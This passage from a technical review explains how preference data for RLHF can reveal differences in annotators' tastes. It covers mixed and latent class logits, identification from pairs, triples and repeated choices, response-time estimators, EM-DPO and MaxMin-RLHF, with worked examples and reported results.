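Their other dataset, a survey about COVID-19 vaccines, had only five choices per person for fitting. Mixing improved the log-likelihood by 1,475 points, but only 7% of this gain carried over to predicting single choices. They recommend reporting both a mixed logit's fit and how well it predicts single choices, since the second measure takes just one more evaluation of the likelihood.

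Engineers usually test a reward model on single comparisons, without using the annotator's other choices. A mixed logit would probably show little advantage in such a test, even if it described the annotators' tastes correctly. It would be more likely to show an advantage if engineers first conditioned it on a few choices by each annotator.

Annotators may also keep making the same kind of choice for reasons other than lasting tastes. In PRISM, people compare answers over several turns in a conversation. Someone who needs quick help with a practical question might choose the shorter answer every time, and a mixed logit that linked those choices would attribute them to a lasting taste for brevity.

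## Which data reveal how tastes differ

Suppose every annotator is anonymous and compares a single pair of answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof that such data can hide any amount of disagreement, however many annotators there are. Let half of them have taste coefficients $\beta$ and the other half exactly the opposite tastes, $-\beta$. If two answers differ in their features by $x$, the share who choose the first is

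$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(x'\beta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-x'\beta) = \tfrac12$$

because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. The split is even for every pair of answers. It would also be even if nobody cared about any of the features, so the comparisons can't distinguish deep disagreement from indifference.

### What pairs leave out

The proof works because the logistic curve minus one half is an odd function, meaning that reversing the sign of $z$ reverses the sign of $\sigma(z) - \tfrac12$. Anyone with tastes $\beta$ cancels someone with tastes $-\beta$. Anonymous pairs can therefore show only how many more people have tastes $\beta$ than $-\beta$. Expanding the curve for small differences in utility makes this more concrete:

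$$P(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[x'\beta] - \tfrac1{48}\,\mathbb{E}[(x'\beta)^3] + \dots$$

All the powers are odd, so pairs reveal the mean and third moment of $\beta$ but not the second moment, which is needed to compute the variance.

For example, suppose half the annotators in one population value an extra 100 words at 2 and the other half don't care about length. In a second population, half also value the words at 2, but a quarter value them at 4 and a quarter at –4. The average is 1 in both populations, and every pairwise comparison produces the same choice shares, but the standard deviation of tastes is 1 in the first and 3 in the second.

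A mixed logit with a normal mixing distribution gives the same standard deviation for both populations, since the data are the same. The model can estimate it only because it assumes a normal shape. In a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the third moment is $m^3 + 3ms^2$. Here the mean is 1 and the third moment is 4, so if the answers differ only slightly in length, the estimate of $s$ will be about 1. That is right for the first population but a third of the true value for the second. If the average taste were zero, $s$ couldn't be estimated even with the normal assumption, because every value of $s$ would predict an even split.

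The cancellation requires people to have opposite tastes on every feature. Suppose everyone values accuracy at 1, while half value length at 2 and half at –2. When two answers are equally accurate, 50% of people choose the longer one. When the longer one is also more accurate by one unit, 61% choose it, compared with 73% if nobody cared about length. If everyone likes some measured feature, no two people have exactly opposite tastes, and varied pairs can in principle reveal the whole distribution of tastes. Transport surveys usually have such a feature because they include price, and everyone prefers to pay less.

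Chidambaram and colleagues' conclusion that pairs are fundamentally insufficient is therefore too strong for data of this kind. But inferring differences in taste from pairs depends heavily on the logistic curve. The drop from 73% to 61% could also occur because people find it harder to compare answers of different lengths.

### Why a third answer helps

Now suppose there are a short, a medium and a long answer, each one unit longer than the last. Half of annotators value a unit of length at 2 and half at –2. When annotators compare any two of the answers, their choices split evenly overall. When they choose among all three, those who like length pick the long answer 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%. The percentages for the long and short answers are reversed for the other half. Overall, the medium answer gets 12% of the choices, whereas it would get 33% if everyone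 were indifferent to length.

If a person values a unit of length at $b$, she picks the medium answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{b} + e^{-b}} \approx \frac13 - \frac{b^2}{9}$$

for small $b$. The average over people depends on $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$, the second moment that pairs leave out. More generally, the second-order term in a logit probability is proportional to $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the probability at the starting point. This is zero at one half, where two equally good answers start, but not at one third.

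Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that such choices can determine the whole distribution of tastes, whatever its shape. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for RLHF, with these conditions:

- Annotators choose among at least three answers.
- Annotators' tastes are independent of the features of the answers they see.
- The features can vary freely, in every direction, within some region around zero.
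- The moments of the taste distribution are finite and don't grow too quickly (the Carleman condition).

The last two conditions work together. Small changes in the features reveal the moments of $\beta$, and the Carleman condition ensures that only one distribution has those moments. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy the Carleman condition, but the lognormal does not, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

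The region around zero can be small, whereas earlier proofs needed a feature with an enormous range. But features of text don't vary freely. If a model includes both length and its square, the two can only move along a curve. The thousands of features that a reward model computes must depend on each other even more. Features also aren't independent of tastes if people judge answers to their own prompts and their tastes influence what they ask.

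The theorem also assumes that the noise is Gumbel. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2020) shows how to identify the moments of tastes without knowing the noise distribution. The method still requires tastes to be independent of the noise, and it restricts which features can affect which options.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested triples on simulated users who chose the phrase that best suited their personality, from a list that included "act wild and crazy". There were three types of user. The first two, each 30% of the population, had exactly opposite personalities. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The table shows how often the trained language models predicted each type's preferences:

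| Training method | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| A model for each inferred type, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| A model for each inferred type, triples | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| A model for each true type | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The results with pairs fit the theory. The opposite tastes of types 1 and 2 cancel out, so the models do little better than guessing for them and reasonably well for type 3. Triples improve accuracy for types 1 and 2, but it remains far below what is possible when the types are known. A choice from three phrases also carries more information than a choice from two, so the improvement may not come entirely from identification.

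### Identified but hard to estimate

Even when the distribution of tastes is identified, some of the most useful facts about it are hard to estimate, such as the share of people who like long answers. Ordinarily, four times as much data halves the error of an estimate. Escanciano (2018), in *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information*, proves that no estimator of this share can achieve that rate in the mixed logit when the analyst doesn't assume a shape for the distribution.

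To achieve it, an analyst would need a score, computed from a person's choice and the options she saw, whose expected value is 1 for anyone who likes length and 0 for anyone who dislikes it. But choice probabilities change smoothly with tastes, so the expected score does too and can't jump from 0 to 1. Someone who values a unit of length at 0.02 chooses the longer answer 50.5% of the time, and someone who values it at –0.02 chooses it 49.5% of the time. The data barely distinguish these two people, although one likes length and the other dislikes it.

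The same result applies to the median and other percentiles of tastes. In some related problems, such as recovering a distribution from measurements with random errors, the estimation error often shrinks only with the logarithm of the sample size. Assuming a normal distribution restores the usual rate, but the estimate then depends on that assumption.

### Can anonymous pairs reveal average utility?

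Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn from anonymous pairs how answers rank by average utility. This seems to contradict the expansion above, in which pairs reveal the mean of $\beta$. If utility is a weighted sum of features, that mean gives every answer's average utility, up to a constant.

Both can be true partly because Shirali and colleagues don't assume any features. Each answer can have any utility for each person, so comparisons of A with B provide only one number, the share who choose A. Suppose two equal groups choose A with probabilities $\tfrac23 + \tau$ and $\tfrac23 - \tau$. Overall, two thirds of people choose A whatever $\tau$ is, but A's average advantage in utility is 0.69 when $\tau = 0$ and 1.41 when $\tau = 0.3$.

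With known features, the analyst can also compare answers that differ less. In the earlier example with two types, suppose the answers differ by one unit of slang, which 70% of people value at 1 and the other 30% at –3. The answer with more slang wins 52.6% of comparisons, although the average value of slang is –0.2. If the difference is 0.4 units, it wins 48.9%. It loses the majority when the difference falls below about 0.7 units, because smaller differences keep everyone on the nearly straight part of the logistic curve.

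This requires utility to be linear in the amount of slang, and it doesn't work for features that are either present or absent, such as a mention of Pell Grants.

The two results also use different standards of success. Identification assumes unlimited data, while Shirali and colleagues ask for a sample size that works for every population with the same average utilities. To show that none exists, they multiply everyone's utilities by a number $\gamma$ and add enough indifferent people to keep the averages unchanged, so the comparisons approach coin flips as $\gamma$ grows.

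In the slang example, the gap between 48.9% and 50% is about two standard errors with 7,600 comparisons. With $\gamma = 10$, 7% of people value slang at 10, 3% at –30, and the rest don't care. The average is still –0.2, but the answers now have to differ by only 0.04 units, and it takes 760,000 comparisons for the gap from 50% to be about two standard errors. An analyst who doesn't know how strongly the minority feels can't tell how similar the answers have to be or how many comparisons are enough.

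### Asking the same person twice

Linking each person's choices reveals much more about how tastes differ. In Hess and van Cranenburgh's example, two types of people with opposite tastes together split evenly on a single choice, as indifferent people would. But when they choose again, most repeat their own choice, which indifferent people would do only half the time.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a formula. Record a choice of A as $Y = 1$ and a choice of B as $Y = -1$, and let $m$ be a person's average answer if she could repeat the comparison indefinitely. Lasting disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of $m$ over people. (This $\tau$ is unrelated to the one above.) If a person's two answers, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, are independent given her tastes, their product averages $m^2$. Over the population,

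$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2] - (\mathbb{E}[Y])^2$$

which is the covariance of the two answers. It follows that

$$\Pr(\text{two people disagree}) - \Pr(\text{one person contradicts herself}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with each other 27.4% of the time. If each annotator had also answered the same questions twice and contradicted themselves 20% of the time, lasting differences between annotators would have accounted for 7.4 percentage points of that disagreement. Without repeated questions, we can't tell how much they accounted for. If A wins 70% of anonymous comparisons, $\tau$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

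The independence assumption is questionable because people remember their answers. Someone who repeats her first choice to be consistent appears to have firm tastes, which inflates the estimate of $\tau$. Engineers could reduce this bias by waiting before repeating a question or by asking about a different pair.

If each person makes two comparisons of varied pairs, the data also supply the even moments of $\beta$ that anonymous pairs miss. A single comparison contributes only odd powers of $\beta$ to the expansion, but multiplying two odd powers gives an even one. The odd and even moments together identify the whole distribution, given the theorem's conditions on features and moments. Chidambaram and colleagues write that pairs are insufficient for any finite number of comparisons per user, but their proof covers only one comparison per user. Working out each individual's $\beta$ is harder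 because it takes at least as many different pairs per person as there are features.

The $\tau$ estimated from repeats of one question measures variation in choice probabilities, which must be converted to get the variance of utility. Shirali and colleagues do this by treating the logistic curve as a straight line, then use the estimated variance to correct DPO. In a simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average utility.

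The correction can also make the estimated reward less accurate. In the slang example, it would estimate the variance of utility at 1.6, when the true value is 3.4. The fitted reward for one unit of slang would rise from 0.10 to 0.17, further from the true average of –0.2. The correction fails here because a minority has much stronger feelings than the majority, and variance doesn't measure that asymmetry.

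### Letting annotators abstain

People can also split evenly because they have no preference and the website makes them choose. Saravanan and colleagues include such people in their model and assume they choose at random. If A wins 70% of forced choices, anywhere from 0% to 60% of responses could come from people with no preference. An abstain button reveals this share directly. Repeating the question doesn't, because people with no preference and people who waver between two preferences both give inconsistent answers.

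One proposal is to use the two measurements to decide how to handle a disagreement. Engineers would ask for more information if many people abstain, personalise the answer if lasting disagreement is high, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. The simulations used 512 anonymous choices per question, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 responses with an abstain button. Only the three kinds of data together reliably led to the right decision, and anonymous choices alone did little better than guessing.

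Real preference data are much sparser than this. Engineers could more realistically estimate the average lasting disagreement over thousands of questions, each answered twice by one person and once by another. They would also need to decide how to interpret abstentions, which could mean a tie, a refusal or two responses too different to compare. The model counts all three together.

If the button says "neither is good enough", it can also serve as the third option that the theorem on triples requires.

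### Response times

People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference. Echenique and colleagues use decision times to estimate average utility from anonymous annotators who each make one choice. They adopt the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average drift $v$ towards the answer the person prefers. The drift is her utility difference between the two answers. She chooses A when the evidence reaches a threshold $b$, and B when it reaches $-b$.

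The probability of choosing A is $\sigma(2bv)$, so without the response times this is the Bradley–Terry model. The average response time is $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$. If we choose units so that the threshold is 1 and an indifferent person takes 10 seconds on average, the earlier example with a majority and a minority looks like this:

| Utility of A, in logit units ($2bv$) | Chooses A | Average response time |
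|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
| –3 | 5% | 6.0 seconds |
| –10 | 0% | 2.0 seconds |

When the minority's utility falls from –3 to –10, its response time falls by two thirds, so response times provide information about strength of preference that the choices lack.

The estimator gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time $t$, then averages:

$$\hat v = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,w_b(t_i)$$

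where $z_i$ is 1 if person $i$ chose A and –1 if she chose B. The weight has an exact formula, which is approximately $b/t - 1/b$ for fast choices and close to zero for slow ones. In the units of the table, a choice made in 2 seconds counts for 4.0, one made in 5 seconds for 1.0, and one made in 10 seconds for 0.16. Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected value of $z\,w_b(t)$ for each person is exactly her own $v$. The average over people is therefore the average utility difference, whatever the distribution of tastes. If utility is linear in known features, an ordinary regression of these weighted choices on the features gives the mean of $\beta$.

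The analyst has to know the threshold $b$, which the method estimates mainly from the fastest responses. This works if everyone has the same $b$. If thresholds differ, the estimate converges to the lowest one in the population, so a few hasty annotators could determine the value used for everyone. One choice per person isn't enough to separate haste from strong feelings. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each known group, such as people using the same interface, but this doesn't help when thresholds differ within a group.

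Fast responses also strongly influence the average. In the example, a careless click after half a second would count for 19, as much as about 120 choices that each took 10 seconds. Engineers would have to remove such clicks without removing people who have strong preferences.

Reading time is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the method to chatbot answers. A person may spend a minute reading two long answers and a few seconds deciding between them. The method can estimate a constant reading time and subtract it, but Echenique and colleagues leave random or varying reading times to future work. For longer answers, they suggest adding a feature to the drift. That doesn't seem to solve the problem, because drift pushes a person towards one answer, whereas extra reading delays her whichever she chooses.

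In simulations that followed the model, the estimator's error kept falling as the sample grew, while the pooled logit's error levelled off. In a test on data from the earlier experiment with immediate and delayed payments, the target was the average of separate logit estimates for each person. The pooled logit's error was 6 to 7 degrees, and the new estimator's error was about 4 degrees with 5,000 choices. This is encouraging evidence that the method tolerates some departure from the model, but the choices in that experiment were simple, with only two amounts and a delay to read.

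### What current datasets record

According to Echenique and colleagues, standard preference datasets for language models don't yet log response times, and large datasets are often anonymous or contain few comparisons per person. PRISM, unlike the anonymous datasets, links each participant's comparisons. Most standard datasets also force a choice between two answers.

OpenAI collected richer data for InstructGPT than it used in training. Annotators ranked more than two answers at a time, so the top answer in each ranking is a choice among all of them. Splitting the rankings into separate pairs discards the evidence this choice gives about how tastes differ. Engineers can still recover that evidence without collecting more data if they store the original rankings with an annotator identifier.

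## Latent classes: a few types of annotator

When engineers store annotator identifiers, they can look for groups of people who choose alike. The standard econometric model for this is the latent class logit. It assumes that people belong to a small number of types, or classes, each with its own taste coefficients, and that the analyst doesn't know who belongs to which. If class $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of the population and has coefficients $\beta_k$, the probability of person $n$'s choices is

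$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \prod_t P_{nt}(\beta_k)$$

where $P_{nt}(\beta_k)$ is the conditional logit probability of her $t$-th choice. A sum replaces the mixed logit's integral, so the computer needs no random draws, and the analyst doesn't have to assume that tastes follow a normal or any other particular distribution.

The model comes from marketing, where researchers wanted to divide shoppers into segments. Wagner Kamakura and Gary Russell published an early version in 1989. In 1994 Joffre Swait sorted buyers of beauty products using their repeated choices among brands and their ratings of each brand's image. *Understanding Heterogeneous Preferences in Random Utility Models* (Boxall and Adamowicz, 2002) applied the approach to visitors choosing among wilderness parks in central North America. In that model, the probability of belonging to each class is itself a logit that depends on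 visitors' motives for the trip. Engineers could use annotators' expertise or native language in the same way.

### Three classes of driver

Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, which came out in print in 2003, compared the model with a mixed logit. In their New Zealand survey, 274 drivers each made 16 choices among three hypothetical roads. They tried two to five classes and settled on three. The table shows what an hour's saving was worth to drivers, in New Zealand dollars:

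| | Ordinary logit | Mixed logit (mean) | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers | 100% | 100% | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| Two-lane road | 2.52 | 7.36 | 3.39 | 7.33 | 1.26 |
| Four lanes, no median | 2.20 | 6.06 | 4.30 | 5.53 | 1.55 |
| Four lanes with median | 1.74 | 6.11 | 1.34 | 5.02 | 1.04 |

Drivers in class 3 are the most reluctant to pay, while those in class 2 are the least reluctant and the most bothered by tailgating. Averaged over the classes, an hour saved on a two-lane road is worth $3.58, less than half the mixed logit's estimate from the same choices.

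The latent class model had the higher log-likelihood, –3,532.9 against –3,594.6, but Greene and Hensher call the overall comparison inconclusive. The comparison was also uneven, because the latent class model let all seven coefficients differ between classes, while their mixed logit let only the travel time coefficients vary and forced each to lie between zero and twice its mean. The latent class model used 23 parameters and the mixed logit used 7.

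### Expectation-maximization

If we knew each annotator's class, we could fit each class separately, and if we knew each class's coefficients, we could work out who probably belongs to it. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two steps:

1. Compute the probability $w_{nk}$ that annotator $n$ belongs to class $k$, using Bayes' rule:

$$w_{nk} = \frac{q_k \prod_t P_{nt}(\beta_k)}{\sum_j q_j \prod_t P_{nt}(\beta_j)}$$

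2. Refit each class to everyone's choices, giving annotator $n$'s choices the weight $w_{nk}$. Set the class's share $q_k$ to the average of $w_{nk}$ over annotators.

For example, suppose the initial guess is that the two classes are equally common, and an annotator has made three choices that each have probability 0.8 under class 1 and 0.3 under class 2. The three choices together have probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$ under class 1 and $0.3^3 = 0.027$ under class 2. The probability that she belongs to class 1 is 0.512/0.539, or 95%. After a single choice it would have been 73%.

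Now suppose that she is one of 60 annotators, out of 100, who chose the longer answer each time, and that the other 40 always chose the shorter one. Each of those 40 has a 2% probability of belonging to class 1. In the second step, the share of class 1 rises from 50% to 58%. The estimated probability of choosing the longer answer rises from 80% to 98% for class 1 and falls from 30% to 7% for class 2. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and the analyst stops when it no longer rises noticeably.

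### A language model for each class

EM-DPO, which Chidambaram and colleagues used to test choices among three phrases, is this algorithm with a language model in place of each class's coefficients. For each language model, the DPO formula gives a probability for every choice an annotator made, and the product of these probabilities determines how likely she is to belong to that model's class. Each model then trains on all the comparisons, with each annotator's DPO loss weighted by her probability of belonging to that model's class.

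They also tested it on opinion surveys from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. A simulated Mexican, for instance, supports using the army against drug traffickers with probability 84%, as in the real survey, and one of the other options becomes the rejected answer. There were 1,500 such people for training, with 32 questions each. The language model was Mistral 7B, and the table shows how often the trained models predicted each country's choices:

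| Training method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Grouping people by the text they preferred | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| A model for each true country | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

On average, EM-DPO was right 73.5% of the time, half a point more than a single model. There was little to gain, since even training on the true countries added only one point. The test also favoured methods with several models, because Chidambaram and colleagues used each country's test data to pick the best model for that country.

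EM-DPO did better on another measure, the gap in implied reward between chosen and rejected answers. Its gap was 13% to 37% larger than with the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have found structure within countries. But the gap also grows with longer training, and EM-DPO trained for five rounds.

### Merging the models by regret

A company could give each user the model for her class, but a new user has no record of choices. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore merge the models into one by minimising the largest regret of any class. Regret is the reward a class loses by getting the merged model $\pi$ instead of its own model $\pi_k$:

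$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]$$

The practical version of the method trains a single model with weighted DPO, starting with equal weights on the classes. It then measures each class's regret, gives more weight to classes with high regret, and repeats. On the survey data, the largest regret for any class was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for an equal mixture of the class models. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. EM-DPO inferred these classes and estimated their rewards, so the results don't show how well the single model would serve real groups.

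### MaxMin-RLHF

An earlier method, from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fits a separate reward model to each class. It assigns each annotator outright to the class that best explains her choices, even if another class explains them nearly as well. It then trains a single language model to maximise the average reward of the worst-off class:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_k \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

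Outright assignment can create classes where there are none. Suppose everyone chooses between long and short answers at random, three times each. If the people who chose the longer answer at least twice go in one class and the rest in the other, the classes appear to choose the longer answer 75% and 25% of the time. These rates reproduce the same assignment, so the algorithm stops. Weighting by probability would bring both rates back towards 50%. This may partly explain why clustering, which also used outright assignment, did worse than the sign estimator in Aouad and colleagues' test.

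Weighting can blur the boundary between classes, while outright assignment can overfit a class with few members. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes a compromise in which each person counts mainly towards one class but keeps a small weight in the others.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on annotators simulated by GPT-4. With 60 annotators from two equal groups, the algorithm classified everyone correctly after four rounds. A single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's when the groups were equal in size. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

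They then compared the trained language models with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the win rates were:

| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin-RLHF gained 12 points for the second group over the last row, but it appears to have learned its reward models from equal groups. Against a single reward model also trained on equal groups, it gained only 4 points, which could be chance with so few prompts.

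Maximising the lowest reward and minimising the largest regret can lead to different choices. Suppose language model A gives class 1 a reward of 4 and class 2 a reward of 2, while model B gives them 9 and 1. The highest rewards the classes could get are 10 and 2. MaxMin-RLHF picks A because its lowest reward is higher. But class 1 has a regret of 6 under A, while each class has a regret of only 1 under B, so EM-DPO's rule picks B.

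Comparisons also provide a better basis for regret than for the minimum reward, because they don't determine the zero point of a class's rewards. Adding 5 to all of class 2's rewards would reverse MaxMin-RLHF's choice without changing any predicted comparison. Regret is a difference between two rewards for the same class, so the added 5 cancels. Both rules still depend on the unit of each class's rewards.

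### What followed in 2025 and 2026

A small group also supplies few comparisons for its own reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the minority group gives MaxMin-RLHF's answers lower scores as the group's share of the data shrinks, and proposes that the groups' reward models share a representation. *MPO* (2025) combines language models already trained for different preferences, which avoids training against several reward models at once.

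*APPA* (2026) adjusts the weights of groups during training. On survey questions, the worst-served demographic group's alignment score on one measure rose from between 0.66 and 0.72 before training to between 0.81 and 0.84 after, depending on the language model. Training on the lowest group's reward consistently produced a lower score for the worst-served group than APPA did, possibly because that method learns from only one group at a time and the group keeps changing.

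Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, retested EM-DPO and MaxMin-RLHF on rankings of four answers. Each ranking was based on one of four criteria, such as truthfulness or helpfulness, and the task was to sort the rankings by criterion. EM-DPO sorted 26.9% correctly and MaxMin-RLHF 27.2%, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. The new method, MoPLEx, sorted 70.9% correctly.

But MoPLEx sorts single rankings, while the older methods are designed to combine several choices by the same annotator. Testing the older methods on one ranking at a time removes their main source of information.

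MoPLEx fits whole rankings instead of pairs. It also adds answers written by a language model to the bottom of each ranking, assuming that annotators would have liked them less. No annotator saw these answers, so they can't provide new evidence about how tastes differ. Without them, MoPLEx's accuracy at predicting which of two answers ranks higher fell from 75.0% to 70.7%, still well above EM-DPO's 59.3%, so most of its advantage over EM-DPO must come from something other than the added answers.

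Another test used single choices between two answers by 12 simulated types of person. MoPLEx identified the type 57.1% of the time, compared with 18% to 20% for older methods. A single choice has only two possible outcomes, so a method that uses only the choice can name at most two of the 12 types. If the types are equally common, its accuracy can be at most 2/12, or 17%. The older methods were about at that limit. MoPLEx probably did better by recognising differences between types in the text of the prompts or answers.

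### How many classes?

Adding a class never lowers the best attainable likelihood, so analysts need another way to decide how many classes to use. Greene and Hensher explain that the usual test, which compares the log-likelihoods of a larger and a smaller model, isn't valid for choosing the number of classes. They point to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which in its standard form subtracts $\tfrac12\log N$ from the log-likelihood for each parameter, where $N$ is the number of observations.

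In their own data, which model has the better BIC depends on what $N$ counts. The latent class model's log-likelihood was 61.7 higher than the mixed logit's, but it had 16 more parameters. The extra penalty is 45 if $N$ is the number of drivers, which favors the latent class model, and 67 if $N$ is the number of choices, which favors the mixed logit. Magidson (2018), in a conference presentation, warns that BIC often keeps improving as the analyst adds classes, so an analyst who follows it can end up with too many to interpret easily.

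With language models, BIC has the opposite problem and would always select one class. Another copy of a 7-billion-weight model would add a penalty of tens of billions, while even perfect prediction of 48,000 two-way choices would raise the log-likelihood by only 33,000 over random guessing.

Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of classes by testing on new data. The reward gap levelled off at four classes, although prediction accuracy showed no trend. They used four for both datasets, even though the personality data contained only three types of person. They recommend also considering memory use, which rises in proportion to the number of classes.

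The data may also not be enough to distinguish that many classes. Suppose half of annotators rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each annotator ranks only three of the four, the results look the same as if half ranked them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D, because no ranking of three answers shows both whether an annotator prefers A to B and whether she prefers C to D. Li and colleagues adapt an earlier proof that, when each answer has its own score, $k$ classes can't in general be identified if each annotator gives only one ranking of fewer than $2k$ answers. Known features or several choices per person can make the classes identifiable from shorter rankings.

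### Where the algorithm starts

The likelihood of a latent class model can have several peaks, and the EM algorithm may stop at a low one. Greene and Hensher found that good starting values were crucial. Researchers usually run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

When each class has its own copy of a language model, the copies must be made deliberately different at the start. If they are identical, each annotator is equally likely to belong to every class. The copies then train on the same data, weighted the same way, and remain identical apart from any randomness in training. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by first grouping annotators with a simpler clustering method. One DPO run took them about 15 minutes on eight GPUs, so several restarts would be practical at that scale.

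Shirali and colleagues object that EM adds a lot of complexity and has no guarantees. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025), a related method in which the class shares can depend on the prompt, does have a convergence theorem, but the algorithm can still converge to a poor solution.

### Are the classes real groups?

Suppose tastes for length follow a bell curve centred on zero. With enough choices per person, a two-class model would produce one class that likes long answers and one that dislikes them, each roughly one standard deviation from the centre. Yet indifference is the most common taste, and there is no gap between the two sides.

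Greene writes in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that the classes can be either a real division of the population or an approximation to a continuous range of tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation. Economists can also let tastes vary continuously within each class, as in *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity*.

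If the classes are only an approximation, they are a weak basis for protecting the worst-off class, because the boundaries between them depend partly on how many classes the analyst chose. Engineers who want to protect a particular social group would do better to record who belongs to it and measure its results directly.

### Classes that differ only in noise

A class can also consist of people who choose carelessly. We can't separate noise from tastes in the choices when both vary, so Boxall and Adamowicz fix every class's noise scale at one. Any difference in noise then shows up as a difference in tastes.

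Scale-adjusted latent class models are meant to separate tastes from noise by sorting people into taste classes and noise classes at the same time. In *Farmers' preferences for high-input agriculture supported by site-specific extension services*, a study from Nigeria, 96% of farmers belonged to a class that chose consistently. The coefficients of the other 4% were 0.13 times as large. Where the consistent farmers would choose an option 95% of the time, the others would choose it 59% of the time. But as Hess and Train point out, these models can't separate noise from tastes any better than mixed logits can.

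Some methods for language models use EM to find unreliable annotators. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how often each annotator's choices are correct and gives less weight to choices that are probably wrong. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) estimates how attentive users are by having them compare answers from a stronger and a weaker language model, since attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often.

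If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, she could be fully attentive and its answers better 60% of the time, or she could be mostly guessing and its answers always better. Cai and Li resolve this by having experts judge a sample of answers to estimate how often the stronger model's are better. They prove that, when this rate is known and equal for all users, the algorithm converges to the right solution as the data grow, which EM can't usually guarantee. But both methods can misclassify users with unusual tastes as careless.

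Careless annotators would affect the two rules for merging models differently. Suppose every class's rewards average zero before training. A class that chooses at random has rewards near zero for every answer, so it becomes the worst-off class as soon as training raises the other classes' rewards. MaxMin-RLHF would then focus on that class, even though its rewards can barely be improved. That class's regret is always near zero, so it would have little influence under EM-DPO's rule. The same would be true of people who choose carefully but care about something the reward model doesn't measure.

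## Estimating one person's tastes from a few choices

The EM algorithm uses Bayes' rule to work out which class an annotator probably belongs to. The same rule works when tastes vary continuously. The analyst estimates the mixing distribution from everyone's choices, then uses it as her starting guess about each person. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, show how a person's own choices update that guess. The density of person $n$'s taste coefficients, given her choices, is

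$$h_n(\beta) = \frac{\big[\prod_t P_{nt}(\beta)\big]\, f(\beta)}{\int \big[\prod_t P_{nt}(b)\big]\, f(b)\,db}$$

where $f$ is the mixing distribution and $P_{nt}(\beta)$ is the logit probability of her $t$-th choice. In Bayesian terms, $f$ is the prior and $h_n$ is the posterior.

A computer can approximate this with random draws from the mixing distribution. In the earlier example with one short answer and two long ones, the four draws of the taste for length average –0.3. If an annotator picks the short answer, the computer weights each draw by the probability of that choice given the draw. The estimate of her taste moves to –2.4, because the lowest draw, –4.1, gets more than half the weight.

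### Households choosing an electricity supplier

Revelt and Train applied the method to a survey in which 361 households each made 8 to 12 choices among four hypothetical electricity suppliers. They set aside each household's last choice and tried to predict it. Using only the mixing distribution, the model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the supplier the household chose. Adding the household's earlier choices raised this to 0.50. The probability rose for 260 households, by an average of 0.25, and fell for the other 101, by an average of 0.11.

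A company could also use the estimates to tell customers apart. Most households disliked long contracts, but the first household in the data wanted one and would pay more than average to stay with its local utility.

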